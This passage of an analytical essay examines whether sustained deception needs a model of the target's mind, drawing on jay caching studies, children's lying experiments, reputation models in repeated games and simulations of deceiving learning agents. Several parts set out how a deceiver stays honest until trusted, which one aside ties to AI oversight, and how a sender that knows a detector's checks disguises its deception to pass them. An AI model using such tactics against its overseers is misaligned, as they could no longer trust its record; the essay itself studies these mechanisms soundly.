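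A sceptic might still doubt this, because the training also taught each raven that an open hole leads to stolen cheese. The raven may have expected theft whenever the hole was open and another raven was next door, without thinking about seeing. The ravens also failed a harder test. A watcher at one hole can't see the whole room, yet the ravens didn't reliably hide food in the blind area. On average they made 2.78 caches there and 1.78 in view, a difference that chance could easily produce. Bugnyar and colleagues accept that this falls short of full human theory of mind, though they don't know how well adult humans would do on the test.

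### Effects that didn't repeat

Other corvid results have held up badly. Legg and Clayton (2014), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers*, reported that these jays preferred to hide food in a tray behind an opaque barrier when another jay was watching. Ostojić, Legg and colleagues (2017), in *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies in California scrub-jays*, reported that jays preferred to hide the food the watcher was least likely to steal because it had already eaten its fill of it.

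In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* (2021), Amodio, Farrar and colleagues ran five experiments on both effects in the same laboratory, with many of the same birds, and found neither. In an exact repeat of the barrier study, the jays put a median of 50% of their food behind the opaque side when watched and 44% when alone. Across the project, four of the seven tests gave results in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

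Amodio and colleagues suspect that the original studies overestimated the effects, but they say their own studies were too small to rule out modest ones. With seven birds, the usual two-sided test gives a significant result only if every bird goes the predicted way, or if the only exception is one of the two birds with the smallest differences. If each bird had an 80% chance of going the predicted way, whatever the size of its difference, the result would be significant only about 31% of the time. The birds were also about five years older than in the original studies.

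None of the five experiments involved scrub jays moving food after a rival had left. Several studies have found that effect, although most were by researchers who worked together. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, still treats it as a sign of theory of mind.

### A record of who saw what

What a jay's behaviour depends on matters more for the numbered argument than how much the jay understands. Scrub jays protect a cache according to whether a rival could have seen it, and apparently according to which rival. This is enough to meet the definition of knowledge tracking. The jay might do it by keeping a record of exposure, a memory of who was there when it buried each cache. If it then moves the food in private, its record for the new cache includes no rivals.

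Even the stress account needs something like a record of which caches each rival was exposed to. To explain how jays distinguish between rivals, van der Vaart and colleagues suggest that seeing a particular rival revives the stress the jay felt while making particular caches. A memory that links those caches to that rival is such a record, whatever it feels like to the jay.

Heyes discusses an analogy from Butterfill and Apperly. An animal that avoids the smell of rot knows no toxicology, but its avoidance works because of facts about toxins. In the same way, a jay's memory of who was present can work because of facts about what rivals know, even if the jay has no concept of knowledge. Butterfill and Apperly also describe a richer state called registration. An animal that tracks registration links a rival to the place where the rival last came across the food, and expects the rival to search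 there.

Representing a rival's beliefs goes beyond recording what it was exposed to, because a rival can also believe in food that never existed. A storer that understood this could plan a decoy, pretending to bury a nut so that the rival would dig there. A storer that only recorded exposure might discover the trick by chance and repeat it because it worked, but it could not plan it.

The caching experiments therefore support a weak version of step 5. Jays fit their deception to what a rival has seen, and they seem to have an internal state that changes when the rival sees more. But this "model" could be as simple as the fraudster's spreadsheet of who has received which story.

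They also don't show that a storer needs even that much. As an invented example, suppose a jay has 20 caches and a rival has seen five of them. Moving a cache uses 1 unit of energy. The rival steals every cache it saw that is still in place, and the jay loses 10 units for each. A jay that never moves anything loses 50 units, one that moves everything whenever it is alone loses 20, and one that moves only the five loses 5. Moving everything protects the food as well as tracking does, but it takes much more digging.

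The blanket rule of always moving the food would still work if a rival learned about it, because the rival would gain nothing by returning to the old sites. The rival would do better to pretend to leave and watch from somewhere hidden. To guard against that, the storer would have to consider that the rival expects the move, and none of these experiments tested whether jays or ravens can do this.

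## How children learn to keep a lie going

A child who lies to an adult often has to answer follow-up questions, and a careless answer can expose the lie. Psychologists use such questions to measure how well children can deceive someone who checks their story.

### The toy behind the child's back

In the usual experiment, an adult plays a guessing game with a child, then puts a new toy behind the child's back, tells her not to look, and leaves her alone with a hidden camera filming. When the adult returns, he asks whether she looked and then what she thinks the toy is. A child who peeked and denied it now has to pretend not to know to keep the lie going. Psychologists call it semantic leakage when a liar reveals something she could not have known if she were telling the truth.

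Trum, writing for McGill University, gives the example of a child who denied looking at a toy, said it was a red dog, and explained the guess by saying, "Because I saw it!"

### What a first lie needs

Lewis, Stanger and Sullivan ran an early version of the experiment in 1989 with 33 children aged between two and a half and three, which Lewis describes in *The Origins of Lying and Deception in Everyday Life* (American Scientist, 2015). Four children resisted peeking for five minutes. Of the 29 who peeked, 11 admitted it, 11 denied it and seven didn't answer. Lewis counts the silent children as deceivers, so his figure is 62% of those who peeked, but a two-year-old who says nothing may just be shy. In a similar study of more than 180 children aged three to six, 35% of the six-year-olds resisted, and every six-year-old who peeked denied it.

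Evans and Lee (2013), in *Emergence of Lying in Very Young Children*, tested 65 two- and three-year-olds. According to UBC Blogs, a University of British Columbia site, 52 of them peeked at a toy and 40% of those lied about it. The rate was 25% among the two-year-olds who peeked and nearly 50% among the three-year-olds. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that 76% of the liars then failed to feign ignorance and blurted out what the toy was.

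The youngest children may not have been trying to deceive anybody. Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues (2022), in *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, followed 252 children from the age of one and a half. At two and a half, 35% peeked, and 27% of those denied it. But 40% of the children who hadn't peeked said that they had. Wrong answers were therefore more common when they made a child look guilty than when they protected her, so many of the denials may have been mistakes. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues conclude that lies at this age are probably spontaneous, not deliberate. Other researchers have suggested that a small child who says "no" may mean that she wishes she hadn't looked.

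A child's one-word denial can mislead an adult even if she has no plan and no idea of what the adult believes, as long as her face doesn't show that she is lying. In one of Lewis's studies, adults watched film of children saying that they hadn't peeked, and did no better than chance at picking out the liars.

### Why the next question is harder

The adult learns much more by asking about the toy. Suppose that 100 children deny peeking and half of them are lying. If 76% of the liars name the toy and one honest child in 25 guesses it, 38 liars and two honest children give the right answer. Then 95% of the children who name the toy are lying, compared with 20% of those who don't. The adult doesn't need to read the child's face or know anything about her character to work this out.

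Even children can use this method. In *It takes one to know one* (2025), Yeter, Kooi and colleagues told 128 Dutch-speaking children aged four to 14 a story about a mother who finds a half-eaten apple in her bed. She asks her two sons who put something there. One says he didn't put anything in her bed, and the other says he didn't put an apple in it. In 73% of cases the children picked out the second boy and could explain that he shouldn't have known about the apple. By age 12, nearly all could.

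Children take years to learn to avoid such slips. *Lying in the Elementary School Years* (Talwar, Gordon and Lee, 2007) summarises a 2002 experiment by Talwar and Lee in which most of the lying three- to five-year-olds named the toy, while about half of the six- and seven-year-olds feigned ignorance.

In *Social and Cognitive Correlates of Children's Lying Behavior*, Talwar and Lee (2008) gave children aged three to eight the toy experiment and several tests of thinking. Of the 150 children, 82% peeked and 64% lied, according to *Children who start lying around three or four*, a parenting website article from The Artful Parent. The tests included false-belief tasks, in which children predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. Children who did better on first-order tasks and on tests of self-control were more likely to deny peeking, and those who did better on second-order tasks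 were better at keeping the lie going.

In one second-order task, Xiaoming and his mother hide a birthday present under a blue bed. While she is out, he moves it under a pink bed as a joke. She sees him through the window, but he doesn't notice. Children are asked where Xiaoming thinks his mother will look. The correct answer is under the blue bed, although the present is no longer there and his mother knows that.

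Talwar and colleagues repeated the consistency test with 172 children aged 6 to 11, using the answer to a trivia question instead of a toy. Half the children peeked, and among those who lied, the ones with better second-order understanding answered the follow-up questions more consistently.

Yeter and colleagues summarise the stages that Talwar and Lee propose:

| Usual age | What the child does | Ability that goes with it |
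|---|---|---|
| About two | Denies having broken a rule, perhaps with no intention to deceive | Self-control |
| Three to four | Denies it and tries to look honest, but gives the lie away when questioned | First-order belief |
| Six to eight | Keeps later answers consistent with the lie | Second-order belief |

Second-order understanding would plausibly help. The adult thinks the child hasn't seen the toy and so can't know what it is. If the child understands that the adult believes this, she can work out which answers would contradict it. But she could also manage without second-order understanding. She could imagine what she would say if she hadn't looked, which means picturing her own ignorance and not the adult's beliefs, or she could follow a rule such as "say you don't know about anything you weren't allowed to see". A correlation between second-order scores and good cover stories doesn't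 show which of these a particular child is doing.

### Teaching honest children to lie

Older children are better at many things, so understanding beliefs and lying might be linked without one causing the other. Researchers can test this by training children to understand minds better and then checking whether the way they lie changes.

Researchers usually test children's ability to deceive with a hide-and-seek game. A child hides a sticker under one of two cups while an adult's eyes are closed, and the adult then asks where it is. The adult looks under the cup the child points to and keeps the sticker if it is there. Otherwise, the child wins it. Many three-year-olds point to the cup with the sticker turn after turn, and lose it each time.

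In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) trained three-year-olds who had been unable to lie in this way. Some learned about mental states such as beliefs, and others learned about physical concepts. The first group began to deceive consistently and were still doing so more than a month later, while the second group deceived significantly less. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the researchers argue that the children hadn't simply memorised their lessons, since they used what they had learned to solve a different problem.

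The children also learned from playing the game itself. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* that Ding and colleagues had the children play on six consecutive days after the training, and that lying kept increasing in both groups. The children who had learned only about physical concepts still lied less than the others, but they too were finding out that pointing to the empty cup wins stickers.

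In a ten-day study by Ding, Heyman and colleagues (2018), young children who couldn't deceive at first learned how by playing the game repeatedly. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) cite the study to support their view that children under four typically need extensive training before they use deception systematically to win. The children needed much more practice than an adult, who would see the trick at once, but far less than a cuckoo lineage or the program that beat KataGo.

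This looks like feedback adaptation, although a child who learns from losing stickers may also come to understand why the trick works. Another experiment by Ding and colleagues gives some support for this, since four days of training in deception improved children's scores on theory-of-mind tasks the next day. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, suspect that the gain was a brief effect of practice in taking another person's point of view.

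The adult in the hide-and-seek game is also an unusually easy target. In Wang and colleagues' version, the adult looked under whichever cup the child pointed to on all ten turns, even after repeatedly finding it empty. A child who discovered the trick could therefore keep repeating it. An opponent who noticed the pattern would choose the other cup, and a child who kept pointing to the empty one would lose every time. So the game tests whether a child can find a lie that works, but not whether she can replace it when it stops working.

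Gao and colleagues tested whether training has similar effects on white lies. They recruited 66 children aged nine and ten who had received a disappointing gift and hadn't pretended to like it. About half spent four 40-minute sessions reading stories about misunderstanding, persuasion and bluffing, and discussing what each character believed. The rest read stories about physical events. Two weeks after the sessions, the first group was more likely to lie to spare the giver's feelings, even after the researchers controlled for memory, self-control, literacy and family wealth. Six months later, the difference had disappeared. The training might only have reminded the children to think about other people's feelings, an effect that could wear off faster than a new ability would.

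### How strong the link is

*Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23 between lying and theory of mind. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.17 from *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children*, a meta-analysis by Sai and colleagues (2021). Both correlations are small. If both scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that about 57% of children with above-average theory of mind also lied more than average, compared with 43% of the other children. Many children lie despite a poor understanding of minds, and many who understand minds well don't lie, perhaps because they think it's wrong.

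The averages cover several different abilities, though. Wang and colleagues report that theory of mind correlated much more strongly with keeping up a lie than with telling one. Gao and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which schoolchildren with better second-order understanding were better at maintaining white lies, but this understanding was not significantly linked to telling them.

Self-control could explain some or all of a small correlation between false-belief scores and lying, since a child has to suppress the true answer to tell a lie. Evans and Lee found that the two- and three-year-olds who did best on a test of holding back an automatic response were the most likely to lie, and they attributed the youngest children's honesty to weak self-control. *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* (2014), a meta-analysis, found that children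 with more self-control also tend to become better at false-belief tasks, but found no effect in the other direction. If self-control correlated at 0.4 with both false-belief scores and lying, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 between them, about as large as the one Sai and colleagues found.

Language could do the same, because a child needs it both to follow a story about a moved present and to invent a cover story. General intelligence is another possibility. In Lewis's work, children who admitted peeking scored more than ten IQ points lower than those who lied.

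Wang and colleagues tried to allow for such things by testing 104 children in China three times at four-month intervals, starting when they were about four and a half. Children with better false-belief scores lied more at the next test, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, siblings, family background, language and self-control. The standardised effects were 0.24 and 0.26, meaning that a child one standard deviation above average in understanding beliefs told about 0.8 more lies in ten turns. Earlier lying didn't predict later understanding of beliefs. Language and self-control can't explain much in this sample, because neither correlated above 0.13 with lying at any of the three tests.

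This study is still observational, so it can't rule out a cause that the researchers didn't measure. Its results also differ from those of two other studies. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying in Children* (Zhao et al., 2021) used the same kind of design with three- and four-year-olds. Children who understood that people can want different things lied more later, and there was weaker evidence of the same for children who understood that seeing leads to knowing. False-belief understanding did not predict later lying. Talwar et al. (2019) tested children at four and again at six and found no link between theory of mind and lying.

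A child may need only a sense that seeing leads to knowing, without any grasp of false beliefs, to deceive an adult who has closed her eyes, as in Zhao and colleagues' study. The caching experiments suggest that jays have roughly this sense. Melis (2010) similarly argues that a child who hides what she is doing needs only to want others not to see it, whereas actively misleading them involves a plan to give them a false belief.

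### Whether lasting lies need a model of the listener

The training experiments show that understanding beliefs makes children quicker to discover how to lie. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (2026) makes a stronger and less plausible claim, citing several of the experiments above as evidence that theory of mind is "required for producing successful lies". But a correlation of 0.23 can't establish that an ability is necessary, and the children who learned to win stickers through practice alone were lying successfully.

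Children eventually track what the listener knows. Klafka (2021), in *The development of lying in young children*, found that three-year-olds misled a competitor but not a friend about where something was, while two-year-olds didn't make this distinction. In a further experiment, she varied whether the listener had a true belief, a false belief or no information, and four-year-olds adapted their lies accordingly. This kind of test can show whether children are tracking what the listener knows or just adapting to feedback.

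Tracking what the listener knows becomes useful when the listener asks follow-up questions. If a child has an 80% chance of answering each question without a slip, and the questions are independent, she has a 33% chance of getting through five of them. If her chance on each question is 95%, she has a 77% chance of getting through all five. A small improvement on each question therefore makes a large difference when a child has to answer many.

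A fixed rule can also fail. Saying "I don't know" works when the adult asks what the toy is, but a child who has already named it might try to explain how she knew by claiming that she heard it bark. That explanation is convincing only if the adult doesn't know that the toy is silent. The child now has to consider both what the adult knows about the toy and what the adult thinks the child knows, and the next question will depend on her answer. A practised liar could prepare answers to the obvious questions, but not to every question a suspicious adult might ask.

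The mother who receives a friend-in-need message has the same advantage if she writes back, but the fraudster can drop her and try somebody else, which a child lying to a parent can't do. A parent at home is therefore a much harder target than the adults in these experiments, who ask a few set questions in one sitting and don't return the next week remembering how the child lied last time.

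## Reputation in repeated games, where the target's belief decides the next move

A parent judges a child's answer this week partly by the lie the child told last week. Game theorists study targets like this with repeated games, in which the players meet many times and each round adds to a record. In these models, a player's reputation is the probability the other side assigns to that player being a certain type, such as honest. The models specify what the target believes after every possible record, so researchers can work out how much a deceiver has to know about a suspicious target.

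### A belief that both sides can calculate

Suppose that a listener gets one report per round from the same sender. The listener thinks it equally likely that the sender is honest, and always tells the truth, or strategic, and lies half the time. Each lie has a one-in-five chance of coming to light. An honest sender always gets through a round with a clean record, while a strategic one does so with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, gives the listener's belief in the sender's honesty after n clean rounds:

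0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ)

This is about 0.74 after ten clean rounds and 0.89 after twenty. A single discovered lie takes it to zero.

A strategic sender with ten clean rounds has told between four and five lies on average, and each raised his reputation as much as a true report would have. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that believing is worthwhile only if at least 75% of reports are true. At the start, the chance that a report is true is exactly 75%, just enough to justify belief. After ten clean rounds it is 87%, so what the listener has learned makes them easier to deceive.

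The sender can tell how far the listener trusts him just by counting clean rounds. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, call the target's belief the "natural state variable" in games like this, meaning that it sums up everything in the past that matters for the next move. A sender who lies only after more than twenty clean rounds is tracking suspicion, even though he only keeps a count, because his lies depend on how honest the listener thinks he is.

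The tally works only if both sides see the same record. If the listener keeps his discoveries to himself, the sender counts ten clean rounds even though there is a 65% chance that the listener has already caught him. The sender would then have to infer suspicion from the listener's behaviour, which is much closer to what people usually mean by modelling somebody.

The listener's calculation also depends on how he expects a strategic sender to behave. If he expects such a sender to tell the truth for the first ten rounds, ten truthful rounds are no evidence of honesty, and his belief should stay at 0.5.

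### Honest until the stakes are high

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed how to decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In his models, people can show reliability only through their actions, so they become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. This gives an enemy a reason to be helpful too, until exploiting the reputation brings more benefit than keeping it.

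In a simplified example, an enemy loses the stake of a round when he tells the truth, because it helps the target, and gains the stake when the target believes a lie. The target always discovers a lie afterwards and never trusts him again. The stake is 1 in each of the first four rounds and 10 in the fifth. An enemy who lies at once gains 1, while one who tells the truth four times and then lies gains 10 − 4 = 6. Waiting is better here only if the last stake is above 5, because the enemy loses 4 by telling the truth and gives up the 1 he could have gained by lying at once.

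Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) tested this on people in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*. In each of 20 rounds, a sender reported on the true state of affairs, the receiver stated what he believed, and the receiver then learned whether the sender had lied. The fifth round counted for more than the others. Some receivers faced a person who wanted them to be wrong, and the rest faced a machine that always told the truth. About 25% of the time, the hostile senders told the truth in the first four rounds and lied in the fifth. This earned them more on average than the other strategies observed, because most receivers who had not yet been lied to were no more cautious in the fifth round.

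A fully rational receiver would have been warier. Ettinger and Jehiel account for the results with a model in which three quarters of the subjects reason coarsely, meaning roughly that they know how often hostile senders lie overall but not when. Suppose such a receiver starts with even odds of facing a hostile sender or a machine that always tells the truth, and thinks that hostile senders lie in half of all rounds. After four truths, his belief that he faces the machine is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5⁴), or 94%. He applies Bayes' rule correctly, but his model of hostile senders leaves out when they lie.

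Telling four truths and then a lie is a fixed tactic that a sender could plan in advance and use on everybody. It relies on how people in general treat a clean record, not on anything a particular receiver does. Because the tactic ends with one discovered lie, it shows how to deceive somebody at the right moment but not how to keep deceiving them.

A bluff can last much longer if nobody tests it. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024), a lecture for MIT students, describes the standard example, which Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts analysed in 1982. A chain store faces possible competitors one after another. Each can enter the market or stay out, and the chain can either accommodate an entrant or fight it at a loss to both. If everybody knows that fighting hurts the chain, it has no reason to fight the last entrant. Fighting the one before can't deter the last, so the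 chain won't fight that one either. By the same reasoning, it never fights and every competitor enters.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the chain is a tough type that always fights. An ordinary chain can then gain from fighting, because later competitors will take it for the tough type. If a competitor would gain as much from an unopposed entry as it would lose in a fight, it stays out whenever the probability that the chain is tough is above 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of competitors left, including itself. Since 0.5⁶ is 1.6% and 0.5⁷ is 0.8%, competitors stay out as long as at least seven remain, so in a series of 1,000, the first 994 stay out.

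These competitors still think the chain is almost certainly ordinary. Because nobody enters, they learn nothing about it, and its reputation stays at 1% throughout. They stay out because an ordinary chain would also fight, so the threat works even though they recognize it as an act.

### How fast a good record wins trust

One weakness of the chain-store result is that it depends on which odd type the theorist assumes. A 1% chance that the chain always accommodates would change nothing. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) found a result that depends less on this choice. They asked what a patient player can be sure of earning if there is some chance, however small, that the player is committed to the action it would most like to be known for.

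The following game, which Cripps and colleagues analyse without the story, could describe a seller who meets a new customer in each round:

| | Customer trusts | Customer is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is honest | Seller 2, customer 3 | Seller 0, customer 2 |
| Seller cheats | Seller 3, customer 0 | Seller 1, customer 1 |

In a single sale, the seller does better by cheating, whatever the customer does, so customers are cautious and the seller earns 1. If customers expected honesty, the seller would earn 2. A customer does better by trusting whenever the seller is more likely than not to be honest.

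Suppose that customers put the chance of a seller committed to honesty at 1%, and that this seller is honest in every round. Let m be the probability of the committed type and a the probability, counting both types, that the customer gives to an honest sale this time. When the sale turns out honest, Bayes' rule changes m to m / a. If a was below one half, m at least doubles. Starting from 0.01, it can go to 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64, but a seventh doubling would take it above 1, which is impossible for a probability. So at most six customers can give honesty less than even odds, however long the game lasts. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, proves the general form, in which the number of rounds where the target gives the action a probability of q or less is at most

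ln(prior) / ln(q)

In this case the value is ln 0.01 / ln 0.5, or about 6.6. With a prior of one in a million it would be 19.9, so even extreme initial distrust delays the seller by only about thirteen more customers.

The seller loses at most those six sales, but it has to be patient to profit from a reputation. If it values each round at 99% of the one before, honesty guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.99⁶ × 2, or about 1.88. At 90%, the guarantee falls to about 1.06, hardly better than cheating.

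Customers correctly expect the seller to be honest next time, though they may be wrong about why. They can expect this without believing that the seller is honest by nature. The seller's behaviour is also completely fixed, and so far it involves no lies.

The result relies on customers who buy once and leave. Wolitzky explains that it can fail when the same patient target stays throughout, because the target may suspect that the other player will behave well until the target relies on them and then behave as badly as possible. No number of good rounds can rule this out, since a player with that strategy would also behave well in those rounds. (An overseer who has tested an AI system only where it could do no harm has the same problem.) The reputation effect returns if the record is so noisy that every sort of situation comes up from time to time, because the target then also learns what the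 other player does when trusted.

### Why a false reputation wears out

A seller earns 2 from each trusting customer by being honest and 3 by cheating. Whether cheating is tempting depends on how well customers can see what happened. If they always notice it, a single lapse shows that the seller is not committed to honesty and ends their trust, so even a strategic seller may stay honest forever.

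Noise changes this, because honest sellers make mistakes too. Suppose an honest sale satisfies 95% of customers and cheating satisfies 50%. If customers are 99% sure the seller is honest, and the alternative is a seller who cheats in one sale out of ten, a complaint lowers their confidence only to about 98%. So a seller with a good name can cheat today and lose almost no reputation, and the same is true tomorrow. But a seller who cheats one time in ten satisfies only 90.5% of customers, and the extra complaints accumulate. On average, customers' confidence falls to 50% after about 270 sales.

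Cripps and colleagues prove in general that, under imperfect monitoring, a strategic player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium in a single encounter. (In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own strategy.) Their follow-up, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), deals with reputations that the player cannot observe.

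This is the closest game theory comes to proving the first three steps of the numbered argument, but it doesn't support the rest. In the first version of the theorem, the target's beliefs are public, so the strategic player always knows exactly what the target believes, and still loses the reputation. Even perfectly tracking the target's suspicion doesn't make a deception permanent if the deceiver keeps giving in to the temptation that the reputation creates.

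The theorem is consistent with the guarantee for patient sellers, because the guarantee concerns average earnings judged from the start of the game. A seller who values each round at 99% of the one before cares mostly about the first hundred rounds or so, and a false reputation may easily last that long.

A reputation can also recover if something renews the uncertainty. Wolitzky describes two ways this could happen. The seller's type may change now and then, as when a business gets a new owner, and even a small chance of this is enough to keep reputations valuable. Or customers may see only the recent past. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, customers' trust depends only on how long ago the seller last exploited anyone, and it grows gradually as that time passes. Once the record customers can see is clean, the seller always exploits them, and the cycle begins again. An old scam can similarly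 become profitable again once enough people have forgotten it. In both cases the deceiver needs to track little more than how much time has passed.

### Bluffing at the right rate

The theorem about fading reputations has an exception that is important to the argument. In the seller's game, suppose the seller cheats exactly half the time. A trusting customer averages 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and a cautious one averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so even customers who know the seller's exact rate gain nothing by becoming more cautious.

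Cripps and colleagues describe equilibria in which the seller is honest half the time forever, whatever has happened before, and customers are more likely to trust after a good report than after a bad one. This difference in trust is just large enough to cancel the seller's gain from cheating more often. These equilibria require a patient seller and a fairly informative record. A reputation for being honest half the time can then be permanent, but one for being honest 60% of the time cannot, because customers would always trust such a seller, who would then start to cheat more.

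A poker bluff works on the same principle. Suppose a player bets 100 into a pot of 100, sometimes with a strong hand and sometimes as a bluff. An opponent who calls wins 200 against a bluff and loses 100 against a strong hand. If one bet in three is a bluff, calling and folding are equally good for the opponent. This is the predator's attack threshold again, c / (b + c), with a gain b of 200 and a loss c of 100. Unlike an individual mimic, which can't choose how common mimics are, the player can choose how often to bluff.

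The opponent may have watched the player for years and know the one-in-three rate, but he can't know whether this bet is a bluff if the player chooses unpredictably. So step 3 of the numbered argument fails for a well-mixed bluff, however much the opponent has learned. The player doesn't need to track the opponent either, because the right rate depends only on the size of the pot and the bet.

Tracking would still help against an opponent who makes mistakes. If he folds 70% of the time, a bluff wins the pot seven times in ten and loses the bet the other three, for an average gain of 40, so the player should bluff more often. Doing so makes the player easier to exploit, because an opponent who notices can profit by calling more often.

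A trusted player may prefer a reputation for sometimes betraying trust. In the seller's game, a seller who could make a binding promise to be honest just over half the time would keep every customer's trust and earn almost 2.5 per sale, compared with 2 for constant honesty. Pei (2021), in *Trust and betrayals*, studies a patient player who wants the trust of short-sighted opponents but gains by betraying them. This player's best promise is also to betray trust only some of the time, but without a way to make that promise binding, no type of player can earn as much as it would bring.

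### Deceiving a program that learns from averages

In these models, targets know what strategies to expect. Many real targets, including computer programs, learn from experience by choosing whatever would have worked best so far. Against some of them, a deceiver can do better by changing its behaviour over time than by lying at any fixed rate.

Suppose that a program receives 900 reports and chooses each time whether to rely on the report fully, rely on it partly, or ignore it:

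| The program's choice | If the report is true | If the report is false |
|---|---|---|
| Relies fully | +3 | −3 |
| Relies partly | +2 | −1 |
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 |

The program picks whichever choice would have earned the most over the record so far. It relies fully on the sender when more than two thirds of past reports were true, relies partly when between one third and two thirds were, and otherwise ignores the sender. The sender gains 2 from a lie that the program relies on fully and 1 from a lie that it relies on partly.

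The best fixed strategy is to lie at random in just under a third of the rounds, which gets full reliance, or in just under two thirds, which gets partial reliance. Either earns the sender about 600. But if the sender tells the truth for the first 300 rounds and then lies in every round, the program relies on the sender fully until round 450 and partly until the end. The sender then earns 2 for each of the first 150 lies and 1 for each of the other 450, a total of 750.

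A review of the program's results at the end may show nothing wrong. It gained 900 from the truths and lost 900 from the lies, for a net of zero. Ignoring every report or relying partly throughout would also have earned zero, and relying fully throughout would have been much worse. Computer scientists say that a learner has no regret if, over a long game, no single choice repeated throughout would have earned appreciably more per round than the learner did.

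A finer review shows that the report was false in all 450 rounds where the program relied partly on the sender, so the program should have ignored the sender in those rounds. A learner that corrects every such pattern has no swap regret. Against such a learner, at least two thirds of the reports must be true in the rounds where it relies fully, and at least one third where it relies partly. The sender can then average at most two thirds of a point per round, or 600 points in all, so it gains nothing by changing strategy.

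The sender's winning script is also fixed in advance. Writing it requires accurate knowledge of how the program learns, which a designer could supply, but the script does not respond to what this particular program does. If the program used only the last 30 reports instead of the whole record, it would stop relying on the sender after about 20 lies, and the same script would earn about 30.

### How many orders of belief pay

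Many researchers think a deceiver gains from reasoning about the target's reasoning. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, using programs that differ in depth of mentalising, the number of layers in their beliefs about each other. A program at the lowest level has no model of other players. A zero-order program models others as being at that lowest level, a first-order program models others as zero-order, and so on.

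In one game, a sender splits 1 unit with a receiver in each of 12 rounds. If the receiver rejects an offer, both get nothing. The lowest-level senders are either random or greedy. Greedy senders offer as little as possible until rejections push their offers up. A zero-order receiver works out which type it faces. It rejects a greedy sender's low offers to get better ones, but accepts anything from a random sender, because rejections can't change that sender's later offers.

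The first-order sender exploits this by simulating the receiver's reasoning. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a greedy sender would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any series of offers, so a run of stingy ones is no stronger evidence against randomness than a mixed run would be. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected it to.

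A deeper reasoner has an advantage only over a target exactly one level below it. In a second game, one player knows which of two payoff tables applies, and the other must guess from the first player's moves. A first-order player misleads a zero-order guesser by opening with the move that would suit the wrong table. A second-order guesser recognizes the bluff and chooses the option that punishes it, winning 2 points per round from the bluffer. But in this framework each player assumes that its opponent is exactly one level below, so a second-order player would misread a simpler one. Alon and colleagues cite several other simulations in which deeper players exploit shallower ones, including de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), who found higher-order reasoning especially useful in unpredictable negotiations.

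*Lying and deception in games* argues directly for step 5, holding that deception, unlike lying, requires a theory of mind because the speaker must have a model of how the audience interprets her behaviour. This follows from its definition of deception as behaviour that leads the audience to worse beliefs according to the speaker's own model of the audience. The first-order sender fits this definition, but its model describes any zero-order receiver, and it could make the same opening offer to all of them. A deceiver can therefore meet the requirement with a general model of its audience.

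Alon and colleagues also discuss deceivers that have no access to the target's reasoning and learn which inputs produce which responses, as the adversary did with KataGo. They point out that this usually works only if the target doesn't adapt and the deceiver can make enough attempts to learn from without alerting it. So a model of the target's reasoning is most valuable when attempts are few and the target adapts.

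### Detecting a deceiver one can't understand

A zero-order receiver can't represent a first-order deceiver, since that takes a layer of beliefs it doesn't have. Alon and colleagues argue that the receiver can still notice that something is wrong. They compare this to ants whose nest contains a parasite that looks like an ant. The parasite's appearance may fool the guards, but it eats without working, which should raise the alarm.

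The ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is pronounced "aleph") adds two checks to an existing framework for planning around other agents' beliefs. The first tests whether the sender's offers look typical of any type of sender the receiver knows, partly by measuring how well the series of offers compresses, since a repetitive series compresses more than a random one. The second compares the receiver's total earnings with what it would have earned against each known type. If no type passes both checks, the receiver treats the sender as unknown and, in the splitting game, rejects every later offer, which hurts both sides.

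By checking its total earnings, a receiver can limit how much a deceiver takes. A receiver that accepts 12 random offers between 0 and 1 expects to earn 6, and has only about a 1% chance of earning less than 3.5. If it treats any total below 3.5 as a sign of deception, a sender posing as random has to give it at least 3.5 to avoid discovery, however clever the sender is.

In the simulations, the sender knew exactly how the checks worked, so it disguised its deception by varying its offers and keeping them high enough to pass, until passing was no longer profitable. The earnings gap still narrowed, and the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The greedier of the two deceivers often declined to play at all, because it expected the receiver to carry out its threat.

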